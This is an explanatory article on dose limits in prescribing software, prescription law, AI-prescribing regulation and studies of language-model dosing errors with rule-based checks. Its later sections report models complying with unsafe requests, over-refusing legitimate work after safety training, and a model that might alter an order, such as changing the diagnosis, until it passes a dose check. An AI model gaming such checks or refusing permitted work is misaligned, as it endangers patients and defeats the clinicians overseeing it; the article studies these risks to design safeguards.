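In the intensive care study of dose alerts, *p* was about 11%, so a hard limit would have been worthwhile only if a dangerous order did at least eight times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. For 39 tablets of Septra, *p* is practically 100%, so a hard limit is worthwhile for almost any *D*. The warfarin stop falls between these two cases, because the combination is usually a bad idea but is occasionally the best treatment available.

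A committee can raise *p* by setting the limit well beyond any normal dose and by writing the rule for the right patients. The opioid caps didn't do the second, since they treated long-term and new patients alike. The committee can lower *D* by providing a quick way to get an exception. A wrongly blocked order is mostly a nuisance if a pharmacist answers in five minutes, but it may be a disaster if the doctor has to wait until Monday. Before turning the limit on, the hospital should know how long an exception would take at three in the morning.

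Hard limits also have to be rare, because approving exceptions takes attention. A pharmacist who gets two requests a week can look at each patient's record, but one who gets 50 a day will start approving them automatically, as the pharmacist in the digoxin case did with the software's warning. That would move the alert fatigue from the doctor to the pharmacist and add a delay.

Many drugs should probably have both a soft limit and a hard one. For Mrs. Gray's drug, which has a maximum of 15 mg, the software could warn about any dose above 15 mg and block any dose above 30 mg. A doctor who has watched her tolerate 15 mg for a year and wants to give her 20 mg could confirm the order and explain why, while an order for 150 mg typed by mistake would be blocked. Allowing 20 mg for patients who need it would also let through some orders that damage a patient's liver. The soft limit also relies on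 a clinician reading the warning. If software chooses the dose by itself, nobody is there to read it, so anything above 15 mg would have to go to a person.

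## What makes a prescription illegal and what software can check

A doctor who prescribes Mrs. Gray 20 mg of a drug with a maximum dose of 15 mg may harm her, but is probably not breaking the law. Whether a prescription is legal depends mostly on the prescriber, the patient, the drug and the reason for prescribing it. Software can look up most of these facts, but it can't determine from records alone whether the doctor had a proper reason.

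### What the law requires

In the United States, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", under the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*. States issue the licences and decide which drugs each profession may prescribe.

US law sets further rules for controlled substances, which it sorts into five schedules. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use, so doctors can't prescribe them. Among the drugs they can prescribe, those in Schedule II, such as oxycodone and the stimulant Adderall, have the highest risk of abuse, and the risk falls through to Schedule V. Prescribers normally need a registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) as well as a state licence. A registration based on one state's licence gives no authority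 in another, according to the DEA's *Practitioner’s Manual* (2023).

Pharmacies may not refill a Schedule II prescription. A doctor can instead write several at once, covering up to 90 days in total, and mark each with the earliest date the pharmacy may fill it. Pharmacies may refill Schedule III and IV prescriptions up to five times within six months. Federal law sets no maximum quantity for a Schedule II prescription, although some states and insurers impose limits, such as caps on opioids.

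A federal regulation, eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* (2026), sets the condition that is hardest to check. A prescription for a controlled substance must have a "legitimate medical purpose", and the prescriber must be acting "in the usual course of his professional practice". The prescriber is responsible for meeting this condition, and the pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility". A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription faces penalties, and so does the prescriber.

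Sometimes the diagnosis alone decides whether an order is legal, even when the drug and dose are the same. An American doctor can prescribe methadone for pain, and an ordinary pharmacy can supply it. For opioid addiction, patients generally have to get methadone through a specially registered treatment programme.

British law has a similar rule for diamorphine, the medical name for heroin. A doctor can prescribe it for severe pain but needs a Home Office licence to prescribe it for addiction. British prescriptions for most medicines are valid for six months, but those for more tightly controlled drugs are valid for 28 days. Official guidance advises doctors to supply no more than 30 days' worth of these drugs at a time, though they can exceed that with good reason. In the European Union, each country sets its own prescribing rules. Pharmacies must generally honour prescriptions from other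 member states, except those for drugs that need a special prescription, such as many opioids.

### What a program can look up

A program would need to run the following checks on an American prescription for a controlled substance, each listed with an example of how it could go wrong.

| Condition | What the program needs | How the check could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed prescriber | State licensing records | The state suspended the licence after the last update |
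| Authority for this drug | DEA registration and state rules | A hospital doctor has no registration of her own |
| Real, living patient | Identity and death records | Someone is using another person's identity |
| Permitted refills | The drug's schedule and refill history | The state classes the drug more strictly than the federal government |
| Permitted quantity | State law and recent prescriptions | The patient has an exemption, for example for cancer pain |
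| Legitimate purpose | No record is sufficient | The doctor entered a false diagnosis |

The hospital doctor in the second row may be acting lawfully, because doctors employed by a hospital can prescribe under its registration by adding a personal code to the hospital's number. A program that required an individual registration would block all their orders.

The law already requires one hard limit in software. The system may not send an electronic prescription for a controlled substance until the prescriber has signed it by proving her identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code from a separate device. This limit works well because the signing takes place in the software, so checking it doesn't depend on an outside record. If the system fails in an emergency, the DEA lets the prescriber telephone a Schedule II prescription to the pharmacist, as long as she sends a written or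 electronic one within seven days.

A secure signature shows who approved the prescription. It doesn't show that she thought about the patient.

### The doctor's state of mind

Juries convicted Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, both licensed doctors, of unlawfully distributing controlled substances. On appeal, the courts had to decide whether prosecutors needed to prove that the doctors knew their prescriptions were unauthorised, or only that the prescriptions fell outside proper medical practice.

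In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held that once a doctor produces evidence that a prescription was authorised, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knowingly or intentionally acted without authority. It set aside the appeal rulings in the two doctors' cases and told the lower courts to re-examine the jury instructions, without declaring the doctors innocent.

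One reason was the regulation's wording, which the Court described as "ambiguous". This makes invalid prescriptions hard to tell from valid ones. If doctors could go to prison for an honest mistake about what is lawful, they might stop giving treatment that is lawful but close to the limit, a problem the Court called "overdeterrence".

The government had proposed asking whether the doctor made an objectively reasonable effort to practise properly. The Court rejected that test because it would make a doctor's guilt depend on what a hypothetical reasonable doctor was thinking. Software could come closer to applying it, for example by comparing a doctor's prescriptions with those of her colleagues. The government also warned that bad doctors would escape conviction by claiming eccentric views about their authority. That risk is real, but prosecutors can still use a doctor's behaviour as evidence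 of what he knew.

*Ruan* is about when a doctor commits a crime, which is a narrower question than whether a pharmacy should fill the prescription. A sincere doctor can still write an invalid prescription, and a state board can still take away her licence. A program that checks orders doesn't have to prove guilt, but it does have to apply the same vague standards of purpose and usual practice. Unusual prescribing is weak evidence that a prescription fails either one, because a specialist who takes the patients other doctors can't help will prescribe unusually high doses.

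If unlawful prescriptions are rare, even an accurate program will wrongly flag many lawful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 controlled-substance prescriptions have no legitimate purpose. A program catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones, which is 999. Only about 8% of the flagged prescriptions are unlawful, so a hard limit based on the flags would block about 11 lawful prescriptions for each unlawful one. The list of flagged prescriptions could still be useful to a pharmacist or investigator.

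### Lawful-looking orders at Done Global

Done Global, a Californian telehealth company, sold subscriptions for online diagnosis and treatment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In November 2025 a jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its former clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled substances and to defraud insurers. In July 2026 she received a six-year sentence and he received a two-year sentence. The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026) puts the total at more than 37 million Adderall pills.

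The company's software was central to the scheme. After a patient's first diagnosis, an "auto-refill" feature generated a message that the patient wanted more, and a clinician signed another prescription. Done paid up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed a prescription every 30 seconds. Brody prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 people he had never evaluated, without looking at any records.

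That averages about 60 pills a person, a month's supply for someone who takes two a day. A quantity limit might not have stopped any of these orders. A refill counter could have missed them too, because a clinician signed each renewal as a prescription. Many of the orders would have looked like ordinary ADHD treatment when viewed individually.

Some of the failures were easy to detect. Clinicians renewed prescriptions for patients who had died or were in involuntary psychiatric care, and a check against death and hospital records could have caught many of these. Software could also have stopped clinicians from signing until they opened the patient's record. But clinicians who earned money by signing every 30 seconds would probably have opened the record and closed it immediately, much as others clicked through compulsory pain assessments. Done also had no reason to add such limits, because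 it made its money from subscriptions that depended on the prescriptions.

Done did not control the pharmacies, and national chains began to block its prescriptions. Ruthia He responded by creating a second company to get around the blocks. Some of Done's patients presumably did have ADHD, so the pharmacies may have had to choose between filling dangerous prescriptions and turning away people who needed the drug.

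Prosecutors proved their case with the pay scheme, the limits on the length of visits and repeated warnings from clinicians and patients' families, none of which appeared in any single order. When staff raised concerns, Ruthia He said she would buy a luxury car for the first person to get arrested. *Ruan* requires this kind of evidence of knowledge.

The law firm AGG calls the Done case the first to charge telehealth executives with drug trafficking based on how their platform worked. In *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking*, AGG warns that a licensed clinician's signature on each prescription may no longer protect a company. Payne (2025) reports in *Adderall Telehealth Startup Indicted After CEO's Conviction* that a grand jury has since indicted Done itself over an alleged health care fraud conspiracy.

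### Prescribing off-label

Doctors may generally prescribe a drug off-label, including at a higher dose than the label gives, if they have good medical grounds, so Mrs. Gray's 20 mg is probably lawful. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supported the doctors in *Ruan*, points out that the FDA later approves many off-label uses.

A program that treated every use not on a drug's label as illegal would do great harm in some places. In the Helsinki newborn unit that tested its own pump limits, it would have blocked most of the drugs doctors gave. A warning is still useful, because a doctor should know that a use is off-label before she orders it.

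Some off-label prescriptions are illegal. US law makes it a crime to distribute human growth hormone for a use that the government has not authorised, so a doctor who supplies it for bodybuilding can go to prison. An off-label prescription for a controlled substance, like any other prescription for one, must have a legitimate purpose. A lawful off-label prescription can still be negligent if the evidence for it is poor, or unaffordable if the insurer refuses to pay.

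### Whether an AI system may prescribe

The federal rule about a "practitioner licensed by law" is open to dispute because the states decide whom to license. Utah and Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions there, argue that prescribing is part of medical practice and so falls under state law. Bressman (2026) replied in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the software is also a medical device under FDA guidance, which would bring it under federal law. As of April 2026, the FDA had not commented publicly on the Utah pilot.

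Both positions could be partly right. A state can decide who practises medicine within its borders and waive its own licensing rules, but it can't waive federal rules on medical devices or controlled substances, and its waivers don't apply in other states. Whether a state can make software a "practitioner" for the federal prescription rule is still unsettled.

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would settle this by letting an AI system count as a practitioner if the state authorised it to prescribe and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill would give Utah the power it says it already has, but would also require the federal review that Doctronic has gone without.

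Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in January 2025 that would allow AI to prescribe drugs. It was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then. His 2023 version never left committee. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) notes that the bill doesn't specify which drugs an AI system could prescribe or whether a doctor would have to review its decisions.

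The bill would amend the general law on prescription drugs but not change the separate rules for controlled substances. Under those rules, someone acting for a practitioner may prepare a prescription for her to sign, but the DEA requires the practitioner herself to determine that it has a legitimate medical purpose. A language model could therefore draft an Adderall prescription, but a doctor would have to make that determination and sign it.

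### When advice becomes a medical device

Software that only advises doctors can fall outside US device law altogether. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions that such software has to meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
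3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the agency intends to apply the law. These are some of its examples.

| Software | FDA's position |
| --- | --- |
| Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Not a device if it meets the other conditions |
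| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, hospital stays and past antibiotics | The agency does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | A device under FDA oversight |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | A device under FDA oversight |
| Recommends treatment to patients or their carers | A device |

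Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. A policy that recommends vasopressin hour by hour would therefore probably count as a device. Insulin programs that read a continuous glucose monitor fail the first condition.

The antibiotic example reflects a change of policy. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single selected answer instead of a list was a device. Under the new version, a specific "output or directive" still fails the third condition, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls this "a bit confusing". It also raises a practical problem, because working out that only one option is appropriate is often the hardest part of the decision, and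 the software may be doing that work.

Hard limits are difficult to classify under the FDA's rules for decision support software. The FDA counts notifications about drug interactions and allergies as support for a professional's decision. A hard stop on the same interaction overrides that decision, so it arguably directs the professional's judgement. A company that replaced its warnings with blocks to improve safety could therefore make its software a medical device in law.

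The European Union is stricter. Its medical device rules require an outside assessment before sale for most software that informs treatment decisions. The EU AI Act of 2024 treats AI in such devices as high-risk, so developers must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

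Human oversight under the Act includes being able to disregard or override the system's output. That doesn't rule out fixed dose limits, because a simple rule that a person wrote, such as "block any order above 30 mg", generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. The software that contains the rule may still be a medical device.

### Who is liable when a limit fails

If a limit fails to stop an unlawful prescription, the prescriber is responsible first. Elite Learning's *Colorado Physician Ebook Continuing Education*, a training course, quotes the federal rule that the prescriber remains responsible for a faulty prescription even if a secretary prepared it. A doctor who signs a language model's draft is in much the same position. Pharmacists, company executives and the company itself can also face charges, as happened to Done and its leaders.

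A patient harmed by a lawful but mistaken prescription would usually sue the doctor or the hospital for negligence. She has to show that her care fell below the professional standard and that this caused the harm. It can help her case if the doctor dismissed a warning from the software. It is less clear when an American patient can sue the software's developer, because courts have not settled how far the law on defective products applies to software. The EU's new product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. They require a patient to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless.

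Wrongly blocking a prescription can also harm a patient, but it is harder to sue over because the patient would have to show that going without the drug, and not the illness, caused the harm. A pharmacist who fills a suspicious prescription risks prosecution if it turns out that he knew it was invalid, but refusing usually risks no more than a complaint. He therefore has good reason to refuse when in doubt, even if most of the prescriptions he doubts are lawful. Developers who expect more lawsuits over missed errors than over delays have a similar reason to make their software block too much.

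### Whether legality should always be a hard limit

Software that ranks treatments should exclude unlawful prescriptions rather than just penalise them, because neither Mrs. Gray nor her doctor can decide that relief justifies breaking the law.

A program can check a prescription only against someone's version of the law, which can be out of date. American doctors used to need a waiver to prescribe buprenorphine for opioid addiction, and each prescription had to carry an identifier called an X-number. Congress abolished the requirement on 29 December 2022. A program that still demanded the number after that date would have blocked lawful prescriptions for a drug that greatly reduces the risk of a fatal overdose.

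Rules also differ by state. A Schedule II prescription is valid for 30 days in Massachusetts and for six months in North Carolina, according to *What are the rules for controlled substance prescription refills?*. If a national pharmacy chain applied the Massachusetts rule everywhere, it would never fill an expired prescription, but it would turn away North Carolina patients with valid ones. When the federal government moves a drug to a less strict schedule, a state may keep it in the old one, so the software has to check both sets of rules and apply the stricter.

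Hard limits are reasonable for facts the program can check against a current and reliable record. If the DEA has revoked a doctor's registration, there is no clinical argument for letting her prescribe oxycodone. Somebody still has to be able to correct the record quickly, because a clerical error could suddenly cut off a patient's opioids. Each rule also needs a jurisdiction, a date, and a person responsible for updating it when the law changes.

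Doubts about a prescription's purpose should go to a pharmacist or another clinician, who can call the prescriber. If software makes the prescribing decision by itself, there may be no prescriber to call. Its developer can avoid the problem by leaving controlled substances off the formulary, but patients who need them would still have to find a doctor.

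## Dosing errors by language models and the checks around them

A language model can read Mrs. Gray's record and her account of the pain, then draft a prescription in seconds. The risk that its advice would harm her varies several-fold between models. It also depends on whether harm means recommending a dangerous treatment, leaving out one that she needs, or both.

### Harmful advice and missing advice

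*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. A panel of doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A model lost points for recommending a harmful action or omitting an important one.

The main comparison covered 20 language models and four medical search tools, which look up guidelines and articles before they answer. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The search tools had the lowest rates.

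More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. That is probably an overestimate, because the grading program often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. The figure still matters for designing limits, because a maximum dose that blocks harmful orders can't add missing ones.

Models also recommend harmful treatment. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue with it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, proposed giving the dose as a slower infusion, with drugs to dampen the reaction.

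In April 2026 the researchers gave the same cases to 101 American generalist doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary reference sources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to GPT-5.4 raised their scores, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. Doctors who used the model sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and left out many of its good suggestions. Adding all of its suggestions to their own plans would have raised their scores above the model's.

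Other generalists had already found these questions hard enough to send to a specialist, so the comparison is weak evidence about routine care. But the best models did better than the doctors on these cases, which weakens the argument that models need limits because they are worse than doctors.

Tests that focus on drugs give less reassuring results. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* used a 2025 guideline to check advice on how long patients should stop taking blood thinners before a spinal injection or nerve block. Stopping too late may cause bleeding around the spinal cord, and stopping too early leaves the patient unprotected against clots.

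| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched the guideline | 64% | 62% |
| Gap too short | 20% | 12% |
| Gap too long | 0% | 22% |
| No specific time given | 16% | 4% |

The two models were almost equally accurate, but ChatGPT's errors were more dangerous. A rule that enforced the minimum gap would catch every answer that gave too short a gap, but none of the others.

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 everyday questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. In 114 questions, the proposed dose broke the limits on the American label, and the models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of these doses. GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model in the test, approved 14.9%, but it also recognised only 51.4% of the permitted doses as permitted. Its overall accuracy was 54.8%, not much better than the 49.6% it would have scored by answering "no" every time.

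Recent models can do much better on general questions. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* tested models on patients' questions about a disease in which bone in the hip dies, and found nothing worse than minor safety omissions in any model's answers, including those from ChatGPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low error rate on questions like these is a poor guide to how well a model will handle dosing.

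### How the errors arise

Some dosing errors occur even though the arithmetic is correct, so giving a model a calculator would not prevent them. One Reddit user wanted to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day, and GPT-4o-mini approved because the total of 4,000 mg was within the general daily maximum. But each dose was twice the single-dose limit. Pablo Garcia's 39 tablets also came from correctly multiplying a number, but the number was in the wrong unit.

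Other errors come from missing information. If someone asks whether they can take another 500 mg of paracetamol but doesn't say when they took the last dose, the right response is to ask. GPT-4o-mini detected that information was missing in only 9.5% of such questions, compared with 78.6% for GPT-5.6-terra.

Models make similar errors on real medical records. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, review the medicines of 277 patients in north-west England using their records, and a clinician checked the reviews. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, but its review was entirely correct for only 46.9% of the 277. The clinician judged each case after seeing the model's answer, which probably made the results look better than they were.

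Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors. More often, the model gave standard advice that didn't suit the patient or acted before it had enough information. A frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. Another patient took ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as one 2.5 mg tablet and one 1.25 mg tablet, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model treated the smaller tablet as a duplicate and advised stopping it. A simple rule against duplicate prescriptions would also wrongly flag the smaller tablet.

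About 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice unchecked. One could have caused severe harm because the model recommended stopping verapamil at once without recognising that the drug was controlling the patient's heart rate.

The factual errors included invented ingredients. Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a drug for angina, but the model treated it as containing clopidogrel in one review, as a calcium channel blocker in another and as an opioid in a third. Looking up the brand in a drug database would have corrected all three errors.

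A model can also give different answers to the same case. When Normand and colleagues repeated the reviews, the model again cleared patients it had first cleared only 62.9% of the time. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) also reports inaccurate and inconsistent dosing advice for patients with kidney impairment.

Models may also go along with a user's mistake even when they have the facts to correct it. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) sent five models requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. For example, a request might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. The models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests.

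Those models are now old, and newer ones resist better. *MedPRESS* (2026) measures how models respond when a patient keeps pressing them over several messages. When the patient demanded medication, GPT-5.4-mini unsafely agreed in 19.1% of cases and Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, in 66.8%.

Pressure from a superior seems to affect language models less than the unsafe request itself. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in about 10 million runs on cases involving an unsafe request, such as one for an opioid prescription without an assessment. With no safety reminder, the models chose a harmful option in 14.3% of runs when the request was neutral and 16.0% when it came as an order from a superior. Text written to manipulate a model can also make it give unsafe advice.

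### Limits in training and in written instructions

Developers can train a model to resist mistakes like these. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini further on 300 illogical requests paired with suitable refusals. On cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, its refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%. However, the trained model complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests.

This kind of training, like a penalty in the reward, changes how likely each answer is but rules none out. The limits a model learns this way are also hard to inspect or update. If the maximum dose of Mrs. Gray's drug fell from 15 mg to 10 mg, developers could not simply find the old figure inside the model and change it.

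A written instruction is much easier to change, since a hospital can add "never exceed 10 mg a day" in a minute. Instructions also reduce errors. In Omar and colleagues' study, a short reminder to verify or escalate anything unsafe cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. Chen and colleagues got GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reject 94% of the illogical requests by telling them they could refuse and prompting them to recall the relevant facts first. That approach requires someone to know in advance which facts will matter.

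Kousar and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. One was a checklist covering strength, earlier doses, timing and missing information. The other was a sheet of facts from the drug labels, including dose limits.

| | Prohibited doses approved | Missing information recognised | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 22.8% | 69.0% | 62.2% |
| with checklist | 0.0% | 95.2% | 30.9% |
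| with drug facts | 28.9% | 33.3% | 65.7% |
| with both | 14.9% | 71.4% | 60.4% |
| **GPT-5.6-terra** | 14.9% | 78.6% | 54.8% |
| with checklist | 5.3% | 95.2% | 42.6% |
| with drug facts | 14.9% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| with both | 12.3% | 76.2% | 62.2% |

With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its overall accuracy fell below the 32.2% it would have scored by approving every dose. Providing the drug facts made both models more accurate overall but worse at noticing gaps. GPT-5.6-terra approved the same number of prohibited doses whether or not it was given the limits.

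A model can make no errors on a test and still be capable of approving a prohibited dose. One that wrongly approves one prohibited dose in 40 would have about a 6% chance of getting through 114 such questions without an error. An instruction is worth including because it takes almost no effort and prevents some mistakes, but somebody has to plan for the orders that violate it.

### A second model as reviewer

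A second model can check the first one's draft for errors, including omissions that no dose rule would catch. Wu and colleagues tried several such teams in NOHARM. Some did worse than a single model, and the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review. Models reviewing a different model's work scored 2.6 points higher on average than models reviewing their own, probably because different models make partly different mistakes.

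*Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* compared GPT-5, GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini on 60 prescriptions for children. Their accuracy at detecting errors ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%. All four gave correct answers in both tested languages for only 23 of the 60. A hospital could have a pharmacist review every prescription on which the systems disagree, but with these four that might mean reviewing more than half of all prescriptions.

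Having a second model review the first model's prescriptions can't guarantee that a particular order is correct. A reviewer that catches 80% of the errors testers plant in prescriptions may catch far fewer of the first model's own errors if both models learned from much the same text. And if a patient's weight is recorded wrong, both models will get the same wrong number.

### A rule outside the model

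Of these arrangements, only a separate program that checks the finished order against a fixed maximum can guarantee anything about every order. The guarantee holds only if no order can bypass the program, and it doesn't protect against a wrong patient weight or a missing rule.

Such a program needs an order with separate fields, because rule-based programs process ordinary language poorly. Kousar and colleagues built a simple rule checker for their 230 questions on paracetamol and ibuprofen, but it could process only 38 and answered about a third of those correctly. A language model can convert the text into separate fields, and the program can then apply its rules to make the decision.

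Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, tested this division of labour on treatment guidelines. On one test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, reached the reference conclusion in 83.2% of cases when it applied the guideline by itself, and in 96.3% when it only extracted the patient's details and a program applied the guideline. On another test, using the program improved the result by less than one percentage point.

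In the same study, the model extracted findings from lung cancer records and the program used them to calculate the cancer's stage. With Qwen3-8B, the stage was right in only about 31% of cases, most likely because the model had extracted the wrong findings. A larger model would probably read the records better, but the program's rules can't detect a misread tumour size.

A rule that applies too widely can also block harmless work. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system that answers clinicians' questions and checks drugs against the patient's condition before it writes documents such as leaflets. When its developers extended the check to every task, the system's score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50 cases. It had started refusing educational questions that only mentioned a drug.

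### One order through the checks

Suppose Mrs. Gray tells her clinic's software that the pain is worse. She takes 15 mg a day, and the model proposes 20 mg.

The model fills in a form with separate fields for the drug, dose, unit, route and frequency, and drafts a message to the patient. A program extracts the same details from the message and compares them with the form. If the form has one tablet a day and the message has two, the program stops both. The pharmacy accepts only forms that have passed the checks, so the model can't place an order any other way.

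The program then checks whether the drug is on the formulary, the list of allowed drugs. This is safer than checking a list of banned drugs because it excludes anything nobody has considered, including drug names the model has invented.

Next, the program takes her test results and other prescriptions directly from her record, because the model might fill a gap in its summary with a plausible figure. The rule for this drug requires a recent liver test, and Mrs. Gray hasn't had one, so the program blocks the increase and requests a test. It leaves her existing 15 mg prescription in place, because an incomplete record is no reason to stop a drug she already takes safely.

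The test comes back normal, and the program applies the dose rules. It adds up all of Mrs. Gray's orders for the drug, blocks any total above 30 mg and sends a total between 15 mg and 30 mg to a clinician. The clinician sees the model's proposal and reasons, the test result and the rule that stopped the order. She might approve 20 mg or decide that Mrs. Gray needs a different drug.

Some systems send a blocked order back to the model for correction. This works well for a missing unit but is riskier for a dose, because the model may keep changing the order until it passes. For example, it might change the diagnosis to one with a higher maximum dose. The program should let the model correct the form's format once and send anything else to the clinician.

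The log records the proposal, the data, the version of the rules and the clinician's decision. If clinicians approve almost every order for 20 mg and the patients do well, the committee may have set the limit too low. The hospital should also follow up a sample of orders that passed, since a count of blocked orders doesn't include the harmful ones that got through.

### How such systems have performed

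Amazon Pharmacy built an early system to prevent errors in the directions on medicine labels. Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, trained a language model on 1,000 directions annotated by experts. The model extracts parts such as the dose and frequency, and the system assembles them into a complete direction. When Amazon tried it in its live pharmacy, near-misses (errors that staff caught before they reached a patient) fell by 33%. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, describes narrow, checkable tasks like this as more practical in the near term than fully autonomous reasoning about drug safety.

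Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*, added a hard limit to a model that translated Japanese reports of side effects, sent to the drug company GSK, into English. Naming the wrong drug in such a report could hide a real danger or create a false alarm, so the researchers treated it as a "never event", an error that a system should make impossible. A program looks up the drug names in both texts and stops the translation if a name appears in only one of them. A person can then correct it.

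One soft check flags documents that don't look like side-effect reports, and another flags words the model was uncertain about. The hard check doesn't recognise misspelled drug names, and Hakim and colleagues evaluated it on only 20 reports. A check that misses one error in ten would still catch all of 20 errors about one time in eight, so a sample this small can't establish that an error never happens.

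In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) applied five rule-based checks to each of five models. The checks looked for problems such as missing fields and actions the model had no authority to take. Without the checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 11% to 16% of scenarios. With the checks on and a clinician available to take blocked cases, every model broke a rule in at most 6% of the outputs that reached users.

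Reaching that figure took much more clinician work with some models than with others. Clinicians would have to handle fewer than 1% of Sonnet 4.5's outputs, but more than half of those from Qwen 7B, a small model. When the researchers removed the clinician and let uncorrected outputs through, Qwen 7B broke the rules in 44% to 50% of scenarios, even with the best version of the checks.

A low violation rate mostly measures whether outputs pass the system's own rules, and outputs that pass can still be harmful. An emergency doctor reviewed 50 outputs from a larger model, Llama 70B, without knowing which ones the checks had blocked. Five of the 30 that had passed were potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically. They contained clinical reasoning errors, such as a misread laboratory result, that the rules weren't designed to catch. None of the 20 blocked cases led to a harmful message,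 but all 20 replacement messages lacked critical information, so somebody still has to take over when an answer is blocked.

Another arrangement keeps a pharmacist in charge and uses the model as an assistant. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement on 91 prescribing errors in 16 specialties. Pharmacists working with the model found about 32% more drug-related problems than pharmacists alone, according to *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*. The model alone did worse than the pharmacists.

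In NOHARM, by contrast, the best models outscored doctors who had AI help. The results probably differ because of both newer models and the choice of task, since pharmacists specialise in checking prescriptions. Neither study tracked whether fewer real patients were harmed.

### When the model knows more than the rule-writer

A maximum dose reflects what a committee knew when it last met. Rules go out of date, as the one requiring an X-number for buprenorphine did. A model that has read a new trial, or more pharmacology than anyone on the committee, could be right when the rule is wrong, and overruling it could then make treatment worse.

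At least some models, however, are better at answering questions about what drugs treat than about which patients should avoid them. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) tested both, and found that larger models did better on the first kind of question but stayed near chance on the second. One likely reason is that much less text covers the dangers. Wikipedia named only 40 of the 600 warnings in the study. The models tested were small, so this is weak evidence about the best ones.

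A model can be given a dose limit and still fail to apply it. GPT-5.6-terra approved 14.9% of prohibited doses even though its prompt listed the limits. Better models will presumably make this mistake less often, but checking the finished order against a rule takes little effort and can catch the mistakes that remain.

Models can also help keep the rules current. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draft the program code for treatment guidelines, then tested and revised it themselves before using it. A hospital could similarly have a model search new research every week for evidence against its dose rules. A pharmacist would then review one proposed change instead of trusting the model's judgement in every order the change affects.

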